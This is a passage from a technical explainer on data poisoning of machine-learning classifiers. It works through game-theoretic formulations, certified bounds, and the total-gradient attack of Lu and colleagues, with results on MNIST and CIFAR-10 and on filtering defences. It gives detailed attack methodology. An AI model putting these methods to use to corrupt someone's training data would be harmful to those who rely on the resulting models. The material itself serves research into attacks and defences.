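In the original game, the attacker must work out how moving a poisoned point would shift the trained parameters, which usually requires second derivatives of the training loss. In the zero-sum game, the attacker needs only the ordinary gradient of the loss at the poisoned point. The point appears directly in the attacker's objective, and its indirect effect through the model vanishes for small moves because the training loss is flat at its minimum.

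Convex losses, such as those of linear classifiers, make the game easier still. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, study a learner who uses sanitization, which means discarding suspicious points and training on the rest. Let $F$ be the set of points that the learner's filter lets through, $n$ the number of clean training points, and $\ell(w; x, y)$ the loss on a single example. The value of the zero-sum game is

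$$M = \max_{D_p\subseteq F}\;\min_w\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{tr}\cup D_p}\ell(w;x,y).$$

Steinhardt and colleagues then swap the maximum and the minimum. This can only raise the value, because the attacker now chooses its points after seeing $w$. Against a fixed model, the attacker can do no better than to put all $\varepsilon n$ points at the single worst position in $F$, so

$$M \le \min_w U(w), \qquad U(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{tr}}\ell(w;x,y) + \varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(w;x,y).$$

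If $\ell$ is convex in $w$, so is $U$, whatever the shape of $F$. A simple descent method can then approach the global minimum.

The min-max attack collects its poison during this descent. It starts with all the weights at zero. At each step, the algorithm finds the point in $F$ with the highest loss under the current model and adds it to the poisoned set. It then adjusts the weights to lower the combined loss on the clean data and that point. The poisoned set is complete after $\varepsilon n$ steps. The algorithm also records the lowest value of $U(w)$ it has found as $U^*$.

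Steinhardt and colleagues prove that $M$ is at least the loss of a model trained on the clean data and the collected poison, and at most $U^*$. The attacker can compute both bounds. The gap between these bounds is at most the algorithm's average regret, which is how much worse its changing models did per step than the best single model would have done. With a suitable step size, average regret shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon n}$. On a large data set, the min-max attack is therefore close to optimal for the zero-sum game.

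### What the bound covers

$U^*$ limits the pooled training loss for every set of $\varepsilon n$ poisoned points that passes the filter, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Steinhardt and colleagues need three more steps to turn this into a limit on the test loss:

- The test loss is close to the average loss on the clean training data. For a linear model with bounded weights, the difference shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.
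- The clean training loss, summed over the data, is no larger than the pooled loss, because no example has a negative loss. This step always holds.
- The learner trains on all of its clean data. A real filter also discards some clean points, so this is a fair approximation only if losing them barely changes the model.

The result is an approximate bound on the test loss for a convex loss and a filter fixed in advance. It also bounds an SVM's error rate, because its hinge loss is at least 1 on every misclassified point. The bound doesn't hold for neural networks, since an attacker might steer their training into a bad local minimum. Computing it requires clean data, which a learner under attack doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for assessing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

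They first applied it to an idealised filter that knew the true centre of each class. The filter removed points too far from their own centre, measuring both the straight-line distance and the distance along the line between the two centres. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the bound on the error rate was 7% for telling images of handwritten 1s from 7s (MNIST-1-7) and 10% for telling images of dogs from fish (Dogfish). None of the attacks they tried pushed the error above 4%.

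The same kind of filter gave much less protection on IMDB reviews, where the min-max attack raised the test error from 12% to 23% at $\varepsilon = 0.03$. These reviews have 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant to the classification, so an attacker has a lot of room within the filter's limits. On text, the bound was also well above what the attack achieved, partly because it ignores the requirement that word counts be whole numbers.

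A real learner has to estimate the class centres from data that may already contain poison, so the attacker can shift the estimates and change which points the filter admits. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, Steinhardt and colleagues used this to raise the error on MNIST-1-7 from 1% to 40%. This doesn't contradict the 7% bound, which applies only to a filter that the attacker can't influence. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05 or less, the image tasks remained safe even with estimated centres.

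### How a zero-sum attacker can waste its poison

The pooled loss is the loss on the clean data plus the loss on the poison. It can be high because the learner fits the poison badly, even if the model is still good on clean data. The bound is therefore conservative, since it can only overstate the harm. This is a more serious problem for an attacker, who may raise the pooled loss without making the model worse on clean data.

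In the averaging example, putting all three poisoned points at the upper limit of 10 moves the average to 0.291 and adds about 291.3 to the sum of squared distances. A zero-sum attacker tries to maximize this sum, which is the learner's training loss, so it would do better with two points at 10 and one at −10, which add about 299.0. Spreading the points apart raises the loss but moves the average only to 10/103, or 0.097, a third as far.

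A regression example shows that the attack can fail completely. The learner fits a line $y = wx$ to 100 clean points, all at $(1, 1)$, so the clean fit is $w = 1$. The attacker may add one point whose vertical distance from the clean line, its residual, is at most $R$. Suppose it places the point at $(x,\, x + R)$. The learner minimises

$$100(w-1)^2 + (x + R - wx)^2,$$

and its best response and lowest loss are

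$$w_* = 1 + \frac{Rx}{100 + x^2}, \qquad \text{loss} = \frac{100R^2}{100+x^2}.$$

The zero-sum attacker puts its point at $x = 0$, where the loss is highest. This adds $R^2$ to the training loss but doesn't affect clean error, because every line through the origin misses the point $(0, R)$ by the same amount, so $w$ stays at 1. An attacker who wants to raise clean error picks $x = 10$, which moves $w$ by $R/20$, the largest shift possible. Further out, a point within $R$ of the clean line leaves the learner less freedom to tilt the line. The zero-sum attacker rejects $x = 10$, the most harmful point, because the training loss there is only $R^2/2$.

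The bound still holds in this example. With $w = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $U(w)$ is $R^2/100$, while the largest mean squared error the attacker can cause on clean data is $R^2/400$. The learner can safely rely on the bound, even though the attack that comes with it does nothing.

Steinhardt and colleagues' attacks avoided this problem on the image tasks because, except at small $\varepsilon$, the SVM fitted the poison almost perfectly, so nearly all the pooled loss came from clean data. The min-max attack even did more damage than gradient ascent on the test loss, which optimizes the right objective but seemed to get stuck in local optima.

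Koh and colleagues repair the attack by adding a target model, whose weights they call decoy parameters. The attacker looks for a model that does badly on the test data but still fits the clean training data fairly well, for example by training on the clean set plus some test examples with flipped labels. It then runs the min-max attack but accepts only points whose loss under the target model is below a threshold. The poison now has a high loss under the current model and a low loss under the target, so the learner can reduce its training loss by moving towards the target. In the regression example, a target slope of $1 + R/20$ and a threshold of $R^2/4$ would rule out the point $(0, R)$ and make $x = 10$ optimal for the zero-sum attacker too. In tests against several kinds of filter, these attacks raised the test error on the IMDB reviews from 12% to 29% with 3% poison.

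### The zero-sum game on neural networks

Lu and colleagues compared the two versions of the game on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 3\%$, using their own gradient method. The table gives the drop in test accuracy in percentage points, so a negative number means accuracy rose. The last two columns come from a separate comparison in the same paper, in which they ran the original min-max attack and Koh and colleagues' improved version.

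| Learner's model | Clean accuracy | Non-zero-sum | Zero-sum | Original min-max | Min-max with target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.79 | 0.02 | 2.55 | 2.79 |
| Fully connected network | 98.04% | 1.50 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.22 |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 1.11 | −0.42 | −0.42 | 0.06 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the non-zero-sum game produces much stronger attacks, but their comparison may not isolate the effect of the objective. For both neural networks, the zero-sum figures are identical to those of the original min-max attack, so they may not come from a separate run. In that case, the attacks compared in those rows differ in algorithm as well as objective, because the min-max code builds its poisoned points one at a time.

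The logistic regression figures come from different runs. The original min-max attack reduced accuracy by 2.55 points, while the zero-sum version of Lu and colleagues' method reduced it by 0.02. Both attacks maximise the pooled loss, so the objective alone can't explain so large a difference. One possible reason is that Lu and colleagues' method keeps each poisoned image's original label, while the min-max attack can also choose the most damaging label.

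Still, none of the zero-sum attacks had much effect on the neural networks. The target model helped only slightly, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of finding a good target. Koh and colleagues obtain their target by flipping labels, which barely affects these networks. Even when Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled points as there were clean ones, accuracy fell by only 0.1 points for the fully connected network and 0.07 for the convolutional one.

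### When the attacker alters every example

The zero-sum reduction works better when the attacker perturbs the whole training set, as the makers of unlearnable examples do. The game then becomes $\max_{D_p}\min_w L(D_p, w)$, and the learner has no clean examples to fit. When the attacker only adds points, the learner can fit the clean majority and accept a high loss on the poison, as it does with the point at $x = 0$.

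Lu and colleagues tested this version with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 94.95% to 16.65% when they perturbed all the training images, but only to 85.77% when they perturbed 80% of them. Perturbing the full set took 1.8 hours, while their non-zero-sum attack with added points took 162 hours on the same network. They did not explicitly limit the size of the changes, so the attacker had more freedom than a data owner whose images must still look normal.

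A zero-sum attack can fail even if the attacker alters every example. Suppose the attacker in the regression example can move each of the 100 clean points left or right by up to 0.5 while leaving $y$ at 1. The training loss is highest with 25 points at $x = 1.5$ and 75 at $x = 0.5$, but the best slope is still exactly 1. If the attacker instead moves all 100 points to $x = 0.5$, the learner fits them perfectly with a slope of 2 and predicts 2 where the clean answer is 1.

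Lu and colleagues used an existing method for unlearnable examples as a comparison. It works similarly, choosing perturbations that minimize the training loss so that the network learns to predict the labels from the perturbations. On a fully perturbed training set, it lowered accuracy almost as much as the zero-sum attack did, so the lack of clean examples probably matters more here than the zero-sum objective.

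## How does total gradient descent-ascent compute poisoned data?

In the original, non-zero-sum game, the attacker's objective, $\ell(w) = L(D_v, w)$, does not depend directly on the poison $x$, so $\nabla_x \ell = 0$ when the parameters $w$ are held fixed.

Gradient descent-ascent, the simplest method for two-player problems, fails here because the attacker's gradient is zero. The method repeatedly moves each player a short way along its own gradient, the attacker uphill on $\ell$ and the learner downhill on its training loss $f$, so the poison never changes. Lu and colleagues instead use total gradient descent-ascent (TGDA), which moves the attacker along a derivative that includes the learner's response.

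### Deriving the total gradient

Suppose the learner has trained to a minimum of its loss. Then the gradient with respect to the parameters is zero:

$$\nabla_w f(x, w_*(x)) = 0.$$

This equation must still hold after a small change in $x$, so the derivative of its left side with respect to $x$ is also zero. The poison affects the left side both directly and through $w_*$, which gives

$$(\nabla_{wx} f)^\top + \nabla_{ww} f\,\frac{dw_*}{dx} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dw_*}{dx} = -(\nabla_{ww} f)^{-1}(\nabla_{wx} f)^\top.$$

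The matrix $\nabla_{ww} f$ is the Hessian, which holds the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. The matrix $\nabla_{wx} f$ holds the mixed second derivatives, with a row for each coordinate of the poison and a column for each parameter. By the chain rule, the total gradient is

$$D_x \ell = \nabla_x \ell - \nabla_{wx} f\,(\nabla_{ww} f)^{-1}\,\nabla_w \ell.$$

- $\nabla_x \ell$ is the direct effect of the poison on the attacker's objective, which is zero here.
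- $\nabla_w \ell$ measures how the validation loss changes with each parameter.
- $(\nabla_{ww} f)^{-1}$ measures how far the learner's minimum moves in response to a push on the parameters. It moves a long way in directions where the training loss curves gently and only a little where it curves steeply.
- $\nabla_{wx} f$ measures how hard a change in the poison pushes on each parameter.

The averaging example, with 100 clean points of mean 0 and three poisoned points at $x$, makes a convenient check. Let $f = \tfrac12\big[\sum_i (x_i - w)^2 + 3(x-w)^2\big]$ and $\ell = \tfrac12 w^2$. Then $\nabla_w f = 103w - 3x$, so the Hessian is 103 and the mixed derivative is −3. Since $\nabla_w \ell = w$, the total gradient is

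$$D_x\ell = 0 - (-3)\cdot\frac{1}{103}\cdot w = \frac{3w}{103}.$$

At $x = 5$, the learner's best response is $w = 15/103$, and the total gradient is 0.0042. Substituting $w_* = 3x/103$ into $\ell$ gives $9x^2/(2\cdot 103^2)$, whose derivative at $x = 5$ is also 0.0042.

At $x = 0$ the best response is $w = 0$ and the total gradient vanishes, so an attacker who starts there never moves, even though it is the attacker's worst choice. An attacker who starts close by escapes, but slowly. With a step size of 100 and a learner who retrains fully after every move, $x$ grows by about 8.5% per step, so reaching the limit of 10 takes 9 steps from $x = 5$ and 85 steps from $x = 0.01$.

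The regression example has the same trap. The attacker adds one point at $(x, x+R)$ to 100 clean points at $(1,1)$, and the total gradient of half the squared error in the slope is

$$D_x\ell = \frac{\big(R + 2x(1-w)\big)(w-1)}{100+x^2}.$$

At the best response, this is zero at both $x = 10$, the most harmful position, and $x = 0$, the harmless position that the zero-sum attack chooses. TGDA therefore could not improve on the zero-sum attack if it started from $x = 0$.

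Larger models can face a milder version of this problem. A model trained on plenty of clean data is already close to a minimum of the validation loss, so $\nabla_w\ell$ is small, which makes the total gradient small too. An attacker whose first poison is a copy of clean data therefore starts near a minimum of its own objective, and chance differences between the training and validation sets may determine the direction of its first step.

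### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

TGDA alternates between the two players. With step sizes $\eta$ and $\beta$, the updates are

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, D_x\ell(x,w), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \beta\,\nabla_w f(x,w).$$

By default, Lu and colleagues take one attacker step and then 20 learner steps, with $\eta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Earlier attacks usually gave the learner one step per round, which Lu and colleagues argue poorly represents a developer who trains until the model stops improving.

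The difficult part is the inverse Hessian. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so its Hessian has more than $10^{14}$ entries and no computer could practically store or invert it. The attacker doesn't need the inverse, though, only its product with one vector. It can find $v = (\nabla_{ww} f)^{-1}\nabla_w\ell$ by solving the linear system

$$\nabla_{ww} f\; v = \nabla_w \ell.$$

The conjugate gradient method solves such a system without forming the matrix. It starts from a guess, usually $v=0$, and improves it step by step, choosing each new direction so that it doesn't undo the progress of earlier steps. Each step needs only the product of the Hessian with a single vector $p$. Automatic differentiation computes this product as the gradient of the number $\nabla_w f\cdot p$, which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary gradients. In exact arithmetic, the method needs at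 most as many steps as there are parameters, but in practice users stop it much earlier.

One last differentiation gives the total gradient, because with $v$ fixed, $-\nabla_{wx} f\,v$ is minus the gradient of $\nabla_w f\cdot v$ with respect to the poison. Multiplying backwards from $\nabla_w\ell$ avoids computing the full derivative $dw_*/dx$. For the attack on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.03$, which uses 1,260 poisoned images of 784 pixels each, that derivative would have 987,840 columns and a row for every parameter.

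### A network that generates the poison

Lu and colleagues don't adjust the pixels of each poisoned image separately. They use a second neural network, the generator, which takes clean training images with their labels and returns altered images with the same labels. The attacker's action is then the generator's parameters $\theta$, and the update becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,D_\theta\ell, \qquad D_\theta\ell = -\nabla_{w\theta} f\,(\nabla_{ww} f)^{-1}\,\nabla_w\ell.$$

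A complete attack has three stages:

1. The attacker trains the generator to reproduce clean images and trains its own copy of the learner's model on clean data. The validation loss does nothing to make poisoned images look normal, so this first training gives the generator a natural-looking starting point.
2. The attacker runs TGDA on both networks, for 200 passes through the data in these experiments. The generator turns a fixed set of $\varepsilon|D_{tr}|$ clean examples into poison.
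3. The attacker keeps the final poison and discards its copy of the learner's model. To measure the damage, Lu and colleagues train a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together.

Many earlier attacks build their poisoned points one at a time, so doubling the poison roughly doubles the work. The generator changes all the points with a single update, and the linear system has one unknown per model parameter, however many poisoned images there are. Lu and colleagues therefore report that the running time does not depend on $\varepsilon$. This holds only for each update with batches of a fixed size. A learner who goes through the whole pool still takes longer when it contains more poison.

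The generator also limits the attacker to poisoned images that one network can produce from clean ones. For MNIST, this network has only three fully connected layers. Lu and colleagues suspect it may be too simple to produce the strongest attacks on neural networks.

### Older and newer relatives

The total gradient is much older than its use in poisoning. *Newton-type Methods for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) traces TGDA to a 1974 paper by Yuri Evtushenko, who studied a continuous-time version for zero-sum problems and proved that it converges. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) extended the analysis to noisy gradients and to games that are not zero-sum. It tested the dynamics mainly on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates data and another is trained to distinguish that data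 from real data.

Unrolling estimates the learner's response without a Hessian inverse. The attacker simulates $k$ training steps, writes the resulting parameters as a function $w^{(k)}(x)$, and differentiates $\ell(w^{(k)}(x))$ through all $k$ steps. In the averaging example, the result is

$$\frac{dw^{(k)}}{dx} = \frac{3}{103}\Big(1 - (1-103\beta)^k\Big).$$

With $\beta = 0.001$, one step captures about 10% of the full response, 10 steps capture 66%, and 50 steps capture 99.6%. As $k$ grows, the unrolled gradient approaches the total gradient. The usual implementation must store every intermediate set of parameters, so memory use grows with $k$.

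Lu and colleagues classify both the back-gradient attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues (2017) and MetaPoison, a targeted attack from 2020, as unrolling. They run MetaPoison with two unrolled steps, averaging over 24 models.

*On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally* (Wang, Zhang and Ba, 2019) introduces follow-the-ridge. The ridge is the curve $w = w_*(x)$, on which the learner has made its best response to the attacker. An ordinary TGDA step moves the attacker and leaves the learner off this curve, so follow-the-ridge adds a correction to the learner's update that moves it along the curve by the amount the attacker's move requires. Zhang and colleagues propose gradient-descent-Newton, which instead gives the learner a Newton step, moving it to where the minimum would be if the loss were exactly quadratic. The loss in the averaging example is quadratic, so one Newton step reaches the best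 response.

The table writes $H$ for the Hessian $\nabla_{ww} f$ and gives each method's form for the poisoning game.

| Method | Attacker's change to $x$ | Learner's change to $w$ | Extra work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent | $\eta\nabla_x\ell = 0$ | $-\beta\nabla_w f$ | None |
| Unrolling | $\eta\,\frac{d}{dx}\ell(w^{(k)}(x))$ | $-\beta\nabla_w f$ | Differentiating through $k$ training steps |
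| TGDA | $\eta D_x\ell$ | $-\beta\nabla_w f$ | One linear system |
| Follow-the-ridge | $\eta D_x\ell$ | $-\beta\nabla_w f - \eta H^{-1}(\nabla_{wx}f)^\top D_x\ell$ | Two linear systems |
| Gradient-descent-Newton | $\eta D_x\ell$ | $-H^{-1}\nabla_w f$ | Two linear systems |

Zhang and colleagues say that TGDA, follow-the-ridge and gradient-descent-Newton require the same amount of computation in zero-sum games, where each needs to solve only one linear system. On a small GAN for handwritten 0s and 1s, with conjugate gradient limited to 16 steps, a pass through the data took 6.08 seconds with TGDA, 6.22 with follow-the-ridge and 4.46 with gradient-descent-Newton. Gradient-descent-Newton loses this speed advantage in the poisoning game, because it must compute a total gradient for the attacker as well as a Newton step for the learner.

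Lu and colleagues chose TGDA because it was the most effective of the three in preliminary experiments. That comparison deserves some caution because they print the follow-the-ridge correction with a plus sign. The plus sign is correct for a leader who minimises, as in Wang and colleagues' version, but the attacker in Lu and colleagues' paper maximises. In the averaging example, raising $x$ by 1 raises the best response by 3/103, while the printed formula would lower $w$ by that amount. If the code used the same sign, follow-the-ridge would have been at a disadvantage.

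### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The theorems concern local solutions called differential Stackelberg equilibria, which Fiez and colleagues define by conditions that an algorithm can check locally. The follower is at a strict local minimum of its loss, the leader's total gradient is zero, and the leader's objective has the curvature of a strict local optimum when the follower's response is taken into account. The leader can't gain by a small change, but a distant action may be much better. In the regression example, $x = 10$ and $x = -10$ both meet these conditions.

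Fiez and colleagues prove convergence for a leader who follows its total gradient and a follower who follows its ordinary gradient, under these main conditions:

- The losses are smooth, and any noise in the gradients averages out.
- The step sizes shrink over time, and the leader's shrink faster, so that the follower has effectively finished responding whenever the leader moves.
- The follower's Hessian has an inverse, and for every action of the leader, gradient descent takes the follower to the same response from any starting point.
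- The leader's own dynamics, with the follower always at its best response, also lead to a single stable point.

If the algorithm starts close enough to an equilibrium, local versions of these conditions suffice. Lu and colleagues only approximate the requirement on step sizes. They give the learner a larger step size and 20 steps for each attacker step, but keep the ratio of the step sizes fixed.

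For zero-sum games, Fiez and colleagues conclude that the algorithm reaches a differential Stackelberg equilibrium with probability 1. For other games, including the poisoning game, they show only that it approaches a stable state of the dynamics. Such a state need not be a Stackelberg equilibrium, and the dynamics can also settle into a cycle.

A zero-sum example from Wang and colleagues helps explain the difference. The leader minimises and the follower maximises

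$$g(x,y) = -3x^2 + 4xy - y^2.$$

The follower's best response is $y = 2x$, which gives the leader a loss of $x^2$, so the solution is $(0,0)$. Gradient descent-ascent with equal step sizes moves away from this point. The total gradient is

$$(-6x + 4y) - 4\cdot\left(-\tfrac12\right)(4x-2y) = 2x,$$

and $y$ has dropped out, so the leader heads for 0 even if the follower is lagging behind. The same cancellation occurs, to first order, near the equilibrium of any smooth zero-sum game. In the averaging example the total gradient is $3w/103$, which depends entirely on the learner's current position. An error in the learner's response therefore affects the attacker's next move directly.

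Follow-the-ridge has a stronger guarantee. Wang and colleagues show that, with suitable step sizes, it converges only to local Stackelberg equilibria, even in games that are not zero-sum. Their result still requires an invertible Hessian and a starting point near the equilibrium. *HessianFR* (2022), which develops a later variant of the method, reports that letting the follower learn faster does not replace the correction, because gradient descent-ascent with two learning rates may still end at a point that is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a local solution of the sequential game.

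Convergence can also be very slow. For zero-sum games, Zhang and colleagues show that TGDA and follow-the-ridge converge at the same rate near a solution. With the best step sizes, each step multiplies the error by $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$, where $\kappa$ is the larger of the two players' condition numbers (the ratio of the steepest curvature to the gentlest). In one of their small GAN problems, the follower's condition number exceeded 10,000. At $\kappa = 10{,}000$, reducing the error tenfold takes about 11,500 steps.

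Gradient-descent-Newton converges at a rate that doesn't depend on the follower's condition number, and a method that uses Newton steps for both players converges even faster. Both methods need to start near the solution, so Zhang and colleagues recommend running gradient descent-ascent first. A poisoning attacker can't do this because gradient descent-ascent doesn't change the poisoned data.

### Why neural networks break the conditions

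Many different parameter settings can give a neural network the same predictions. In a ReLU network, for instance, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the predictions unchanged. The training loss is flat along directions that rescale the weights this way, so its Hessian at a minimum is singular, meaning it has no inverse.

A singular Hessian isn't always a problem. Suppose the learner in the averaging example writes its estimate as a product $w = ab$ and trains $a$ and $b$ separately. The Hessian at any minimum is then

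$$103\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab\\ ab & a^2\end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is zero. Only the product $ab$ affects the validation loss, however, and its response to the poison is still 3/103. If at least one of $a$ and $b$ is nonzero, conjugate gradient starting from zero finds the right total gradient in one step, because it never moves in the flat direction.

TGDA runs into difficulty when changing the model's parameters in some direction leaves the training loss unchanged but alters predictions on new inputs. The validation loss then has a slope in a direction where the Hessian is zero, so the linear system has no solution. The learner has several best responses, and TGDA does not specify which one to use, so the result depends on where conjugate gradient stops.

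Directions in which the training loss is nearly flat also cause problems. If the loss has curvature 0.001 in some direction, the inverse Hessian turns a push of size 1 into a movement of 1,000. Unrolling through 20 steps of size 0.1 gives a movement of about 2, and a learner who took 100 such steps would move by about 10. The total gradient describes a learner who trains forever. For a developer who stops early, an unrolled gradient may therefore be the better prediction, even though it only approximates the total gradient.

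Training can also stop at a point where the loss curves downwards in some directions, which makes the Hessian indefinite. The formula may then predict a response in the wrong direction. For example, $f = -\tfrac12w^2 - xw$ has a stationary point in $w$ at $w = -x$. Raising $x$ lowers this point, so the formula predicts that $w$ will fall. But the point is a maximum, so a learner who starts at the old stationary point and follows gradient descent will move up.

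Conjugate gradient also relies on positive curvature and can fail on an indefinite matrix. To avoid this in their GAN experiments, Wang and colleagues added a small penalty on large weights and multiplied both sides of the linear system by the Hessian, which gives a matrix, $H^2$, with no negative eigenvalues. Squaring the Hessian also squares its condition number, turning 10,000 into 100 million. Multiplying both sides by the Hessian doesn't correct the sign error in the example, because the solution is still the inverse of the original Hessian times the same vector. Follow-the-ridge remains in use in other fields. For example, *Generative modeling using evolved quantum Boltzmann machines* (2025) proposes it for training quantum generative models, with the same inverse Hessian in its update.

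Research on influence functions also provides direct evidence that such predictions can be unreliable. An influence function estimates how a model's parameters would change if one training point changed slightly, using the same inverse Hessian and mixed derivatives as the total gradient. When describing an earlier attack, Lu and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that influence functions are inaccurate for neural networks. This is a reason to be cautious about TGDA as well, although TGDA recomputes its prediction after each small step and so doesn't have to extrapolate as far.

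The derivation also assumes that the learner has finished training, while TGDA uses the formula after a limited number of steps. In the averaging example, suppose the poison is at $x=1$ and the learner is still at $w = -0.05$, although its best response is 0.029. The total gradient is then −0.0015, which moves the poison towards the harmless point $x=0$. More learner steps per round reduce this error but take more time.

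Even a correct total gradient follows only one of the learner's many minima. During the attack, the simulated learner keeps its parameters from round to round, so it usually stays near the model it started from. The real learner starts from fresh random parameters and may end at a different minimum. Lu and colleagues also tried restarting each learner update from the clean model's parameters, but those also come from a single training run.

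## How much damage has the method done to neural networks?

Lu and colleagues measured the damage from TGDA by training models from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together. They reported the drop in test accuracy compared with training on the clean data alone.

### The 2022 experiments

The experiments tested the attack on five image classifiers with ε = 3%, so the attacker could add poisoned images equal to 3% of the training set. On MNIST, the classifiers were logistic regression, a fully connected network with three layers, and a convolutional network with two convolutional layers. On CIFAR-10, they were a small convolutional network and ResNet-18. The 70/30 split left 35,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so the attacker could add 1,050. The clean and poisoned training runs had the same settings, because a shorter run on the poisoned data could have lowered accuracy by itself.

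Lu and colleagues ran several older attacks for comparison. The simplest, label flipping, replaced each MNIST label $y$ with $10 - y$. (Taken literally, this rule leaves every 5 correctly labelled and gives every 0 the invalid label 10.) The back-gradient attack was too slow for CIFAR-10, so they used the targeted attack MetaPoison there. The table gives the drop in test accuracy in percentage points and the hours each attack needed to compute its poison.

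| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Flipped labels | Back-gradient or MetaPoison | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 (27 h) | 2.79 (1.1 h) |
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 (239 h) | 1.50 (15 h) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 (2,153 h) | 1.11 (75 h) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 69.44% | 0.45 | 1.13 (35 h) | 4.29 (42 h) |
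| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 2.05 (108 h) | 5.54 (162 h on 8 GPUs) |

Two of these drops don't match the accuracies in the same paper. Those accuracies imply a drop of 0.11 instead of 0.09 for back-gradient on the convolutional network, and 1.30 instead of 1.13 for MetaPoison. Neither correction changes the ranking.

TGDA did more harm than these other attacks on every model, and its results varied little over three runs. On the MNIST convolutional network, the back-gradient attack ran for about 90 days and made the learner misclassify roughly ten more of the 10,000 test images. Lu and colleagues describe TGDA as at least ten times faster than earlier methods. That is true of back-gradient, but the min-max attack with a target model took 246 hours on the same network, only about three times as long as TGDA.

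The back-gradient attack had seemed much more effective in its original tests, which used 1,000 training images. Lu and colleagues tried it and an older attack on SVMs with training sets of different sizes, always with 3% poison. Both did less damage as the training set grew, so results from a small sample of MNIST can't be assumed to hold for the whole collection. The size of the data would make no difference in the averaging example, where the possible shift depends only on ε and the limits on $x$.

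To get the ResNet-18 figure, Lu and colleagues split the data into eight parts and attacked each one separately on its own GPU, because running TGDA on the full problem took too much computation. Each run therefore modeled a learner with an eighth of the data, while the real learner trained on all of it. The attack was still the most damaging one in the paper.

A drop of a few points in accuracy can mean a large increase in the error rate. ResNet-18 misclassified 5.05% of the test images after clean training and 10.59% after poisoning, so 3% poison more than doubled its errors. Errors also more than doubled on the MNIST convolutional network, from 0.87% to 1.98%. On the small CIFAR-10 network, poisoning raised the error rate from 30.56% to 34.85%.

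### What happens when the settings change

Lu and colleagues varied the number of steps each player takes per round. The drops below are for MNIST.

| Attacker steps | Learner steps | Logistic regression | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.38 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 20 | 2.79 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.06 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.57 | 1.19 |

The attack almost entirely fails with no learner steps, because the simulated model stays at its clean parameters, where the total gradient is small. A single learner step per round restores most of the damage. The attack therefore depends on tracking the learner's response, as one would expect if the game describes the problem correctly.

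The rest of the table is harder to explain. The default gives the learner 20 steps so that it trains more fully, but the most harm came from giving the attacker 20 steps and the learner one, which took ten times as much computation. If more steps for both sides brought the algorithm closer to an equilibrium, 20 steps each should have done at least as much harm. That setting did less harm than the default on both models, and Lu and colleagues don't explain why.

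Restarting the simulated learner from the clean model in each round (a cold start) reduced the damage from 1.50 to 1.27 points on the fully connected network and from 1.11 to 0.80 on the convolutional one. One likely reason is that a few steps from the clean model don't take the learner far towards its best response.

Skipping the generator's initial training on clean images reduced the damage much more, from 2.79 to 0.26 points on logistic regression, from 1.50 to 0.57 on the fully connected network and from 1.11 to 0.41 on the convolutional one. Lu and colleagues conclude that poison has to resemble clean data. But their game doesn't reward resemblance, and the generator could in principle reach the same final parameters from either starting point. A solver that found the attacker's best move would therefore do equally well from both. The result is better evidence that TGDA gets stuck when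 it starts from a poor initialization.

The transfer tests point the same way. Here the attacker designs the poison against one model, and the learner trains another.

| Model the attacker simulated | Drop for logistic regression | Drop for fully connected | Drop for convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Fully connected | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

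An attacker who simulates the wrong model can lose nearly all of the attack's effect, as the first two rows show. The convolutional network was a good surrogate for all three models, and poison designed against it hurt logistic regression more than poison designed against logistic regression itself. This wouldn't have happened if TGDA had found the most damaging poison, because the attacker had the same generator and the same number of points in both cases. Logistic regression has a convex loss, so the irregular training loss of a neural network can't be the reason TGDA missed a better attack.

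Raising ε helped the attacker only modestly. According to later figures from the same group, ResNet-18 lost 6.28 points at ε = 10% and 17.21 at ε = 100%. The MNIST convolutional network lost 1.31 and 4.76 points, respectively.

### Tests with filtering and augmentation

Lu and colleagues then tested four defences that the attacker had not planned for. Three sanitize the training data by removing 3% of the points. The loss defence removes the points with the highest loss, the influence defence removes those with the largest estimated effect on the model, and Sever removes those whose gradients stand out most along the main direction in which the gradients vary. The fourth, MaxUp, is a form of data augmentation that makes randomly perturbed copies of the training examples and trains the model to reduce the worst loss among the copies.

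| Learner's model | No defence | Loss | Influence | Sever | MaxUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 2.56 | 2.45 | 2.13 | 2.77 |
| Fully connected | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| Convolutional | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.11 |

Sever, the defense that worked best, removed only about a quarter of the damage to logistic regression and an eighth of the damage to the two networks, though Lu and colleagues write that it greatly reduces the attack's effectiveness.

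### Small pictures and a well-informed attacker

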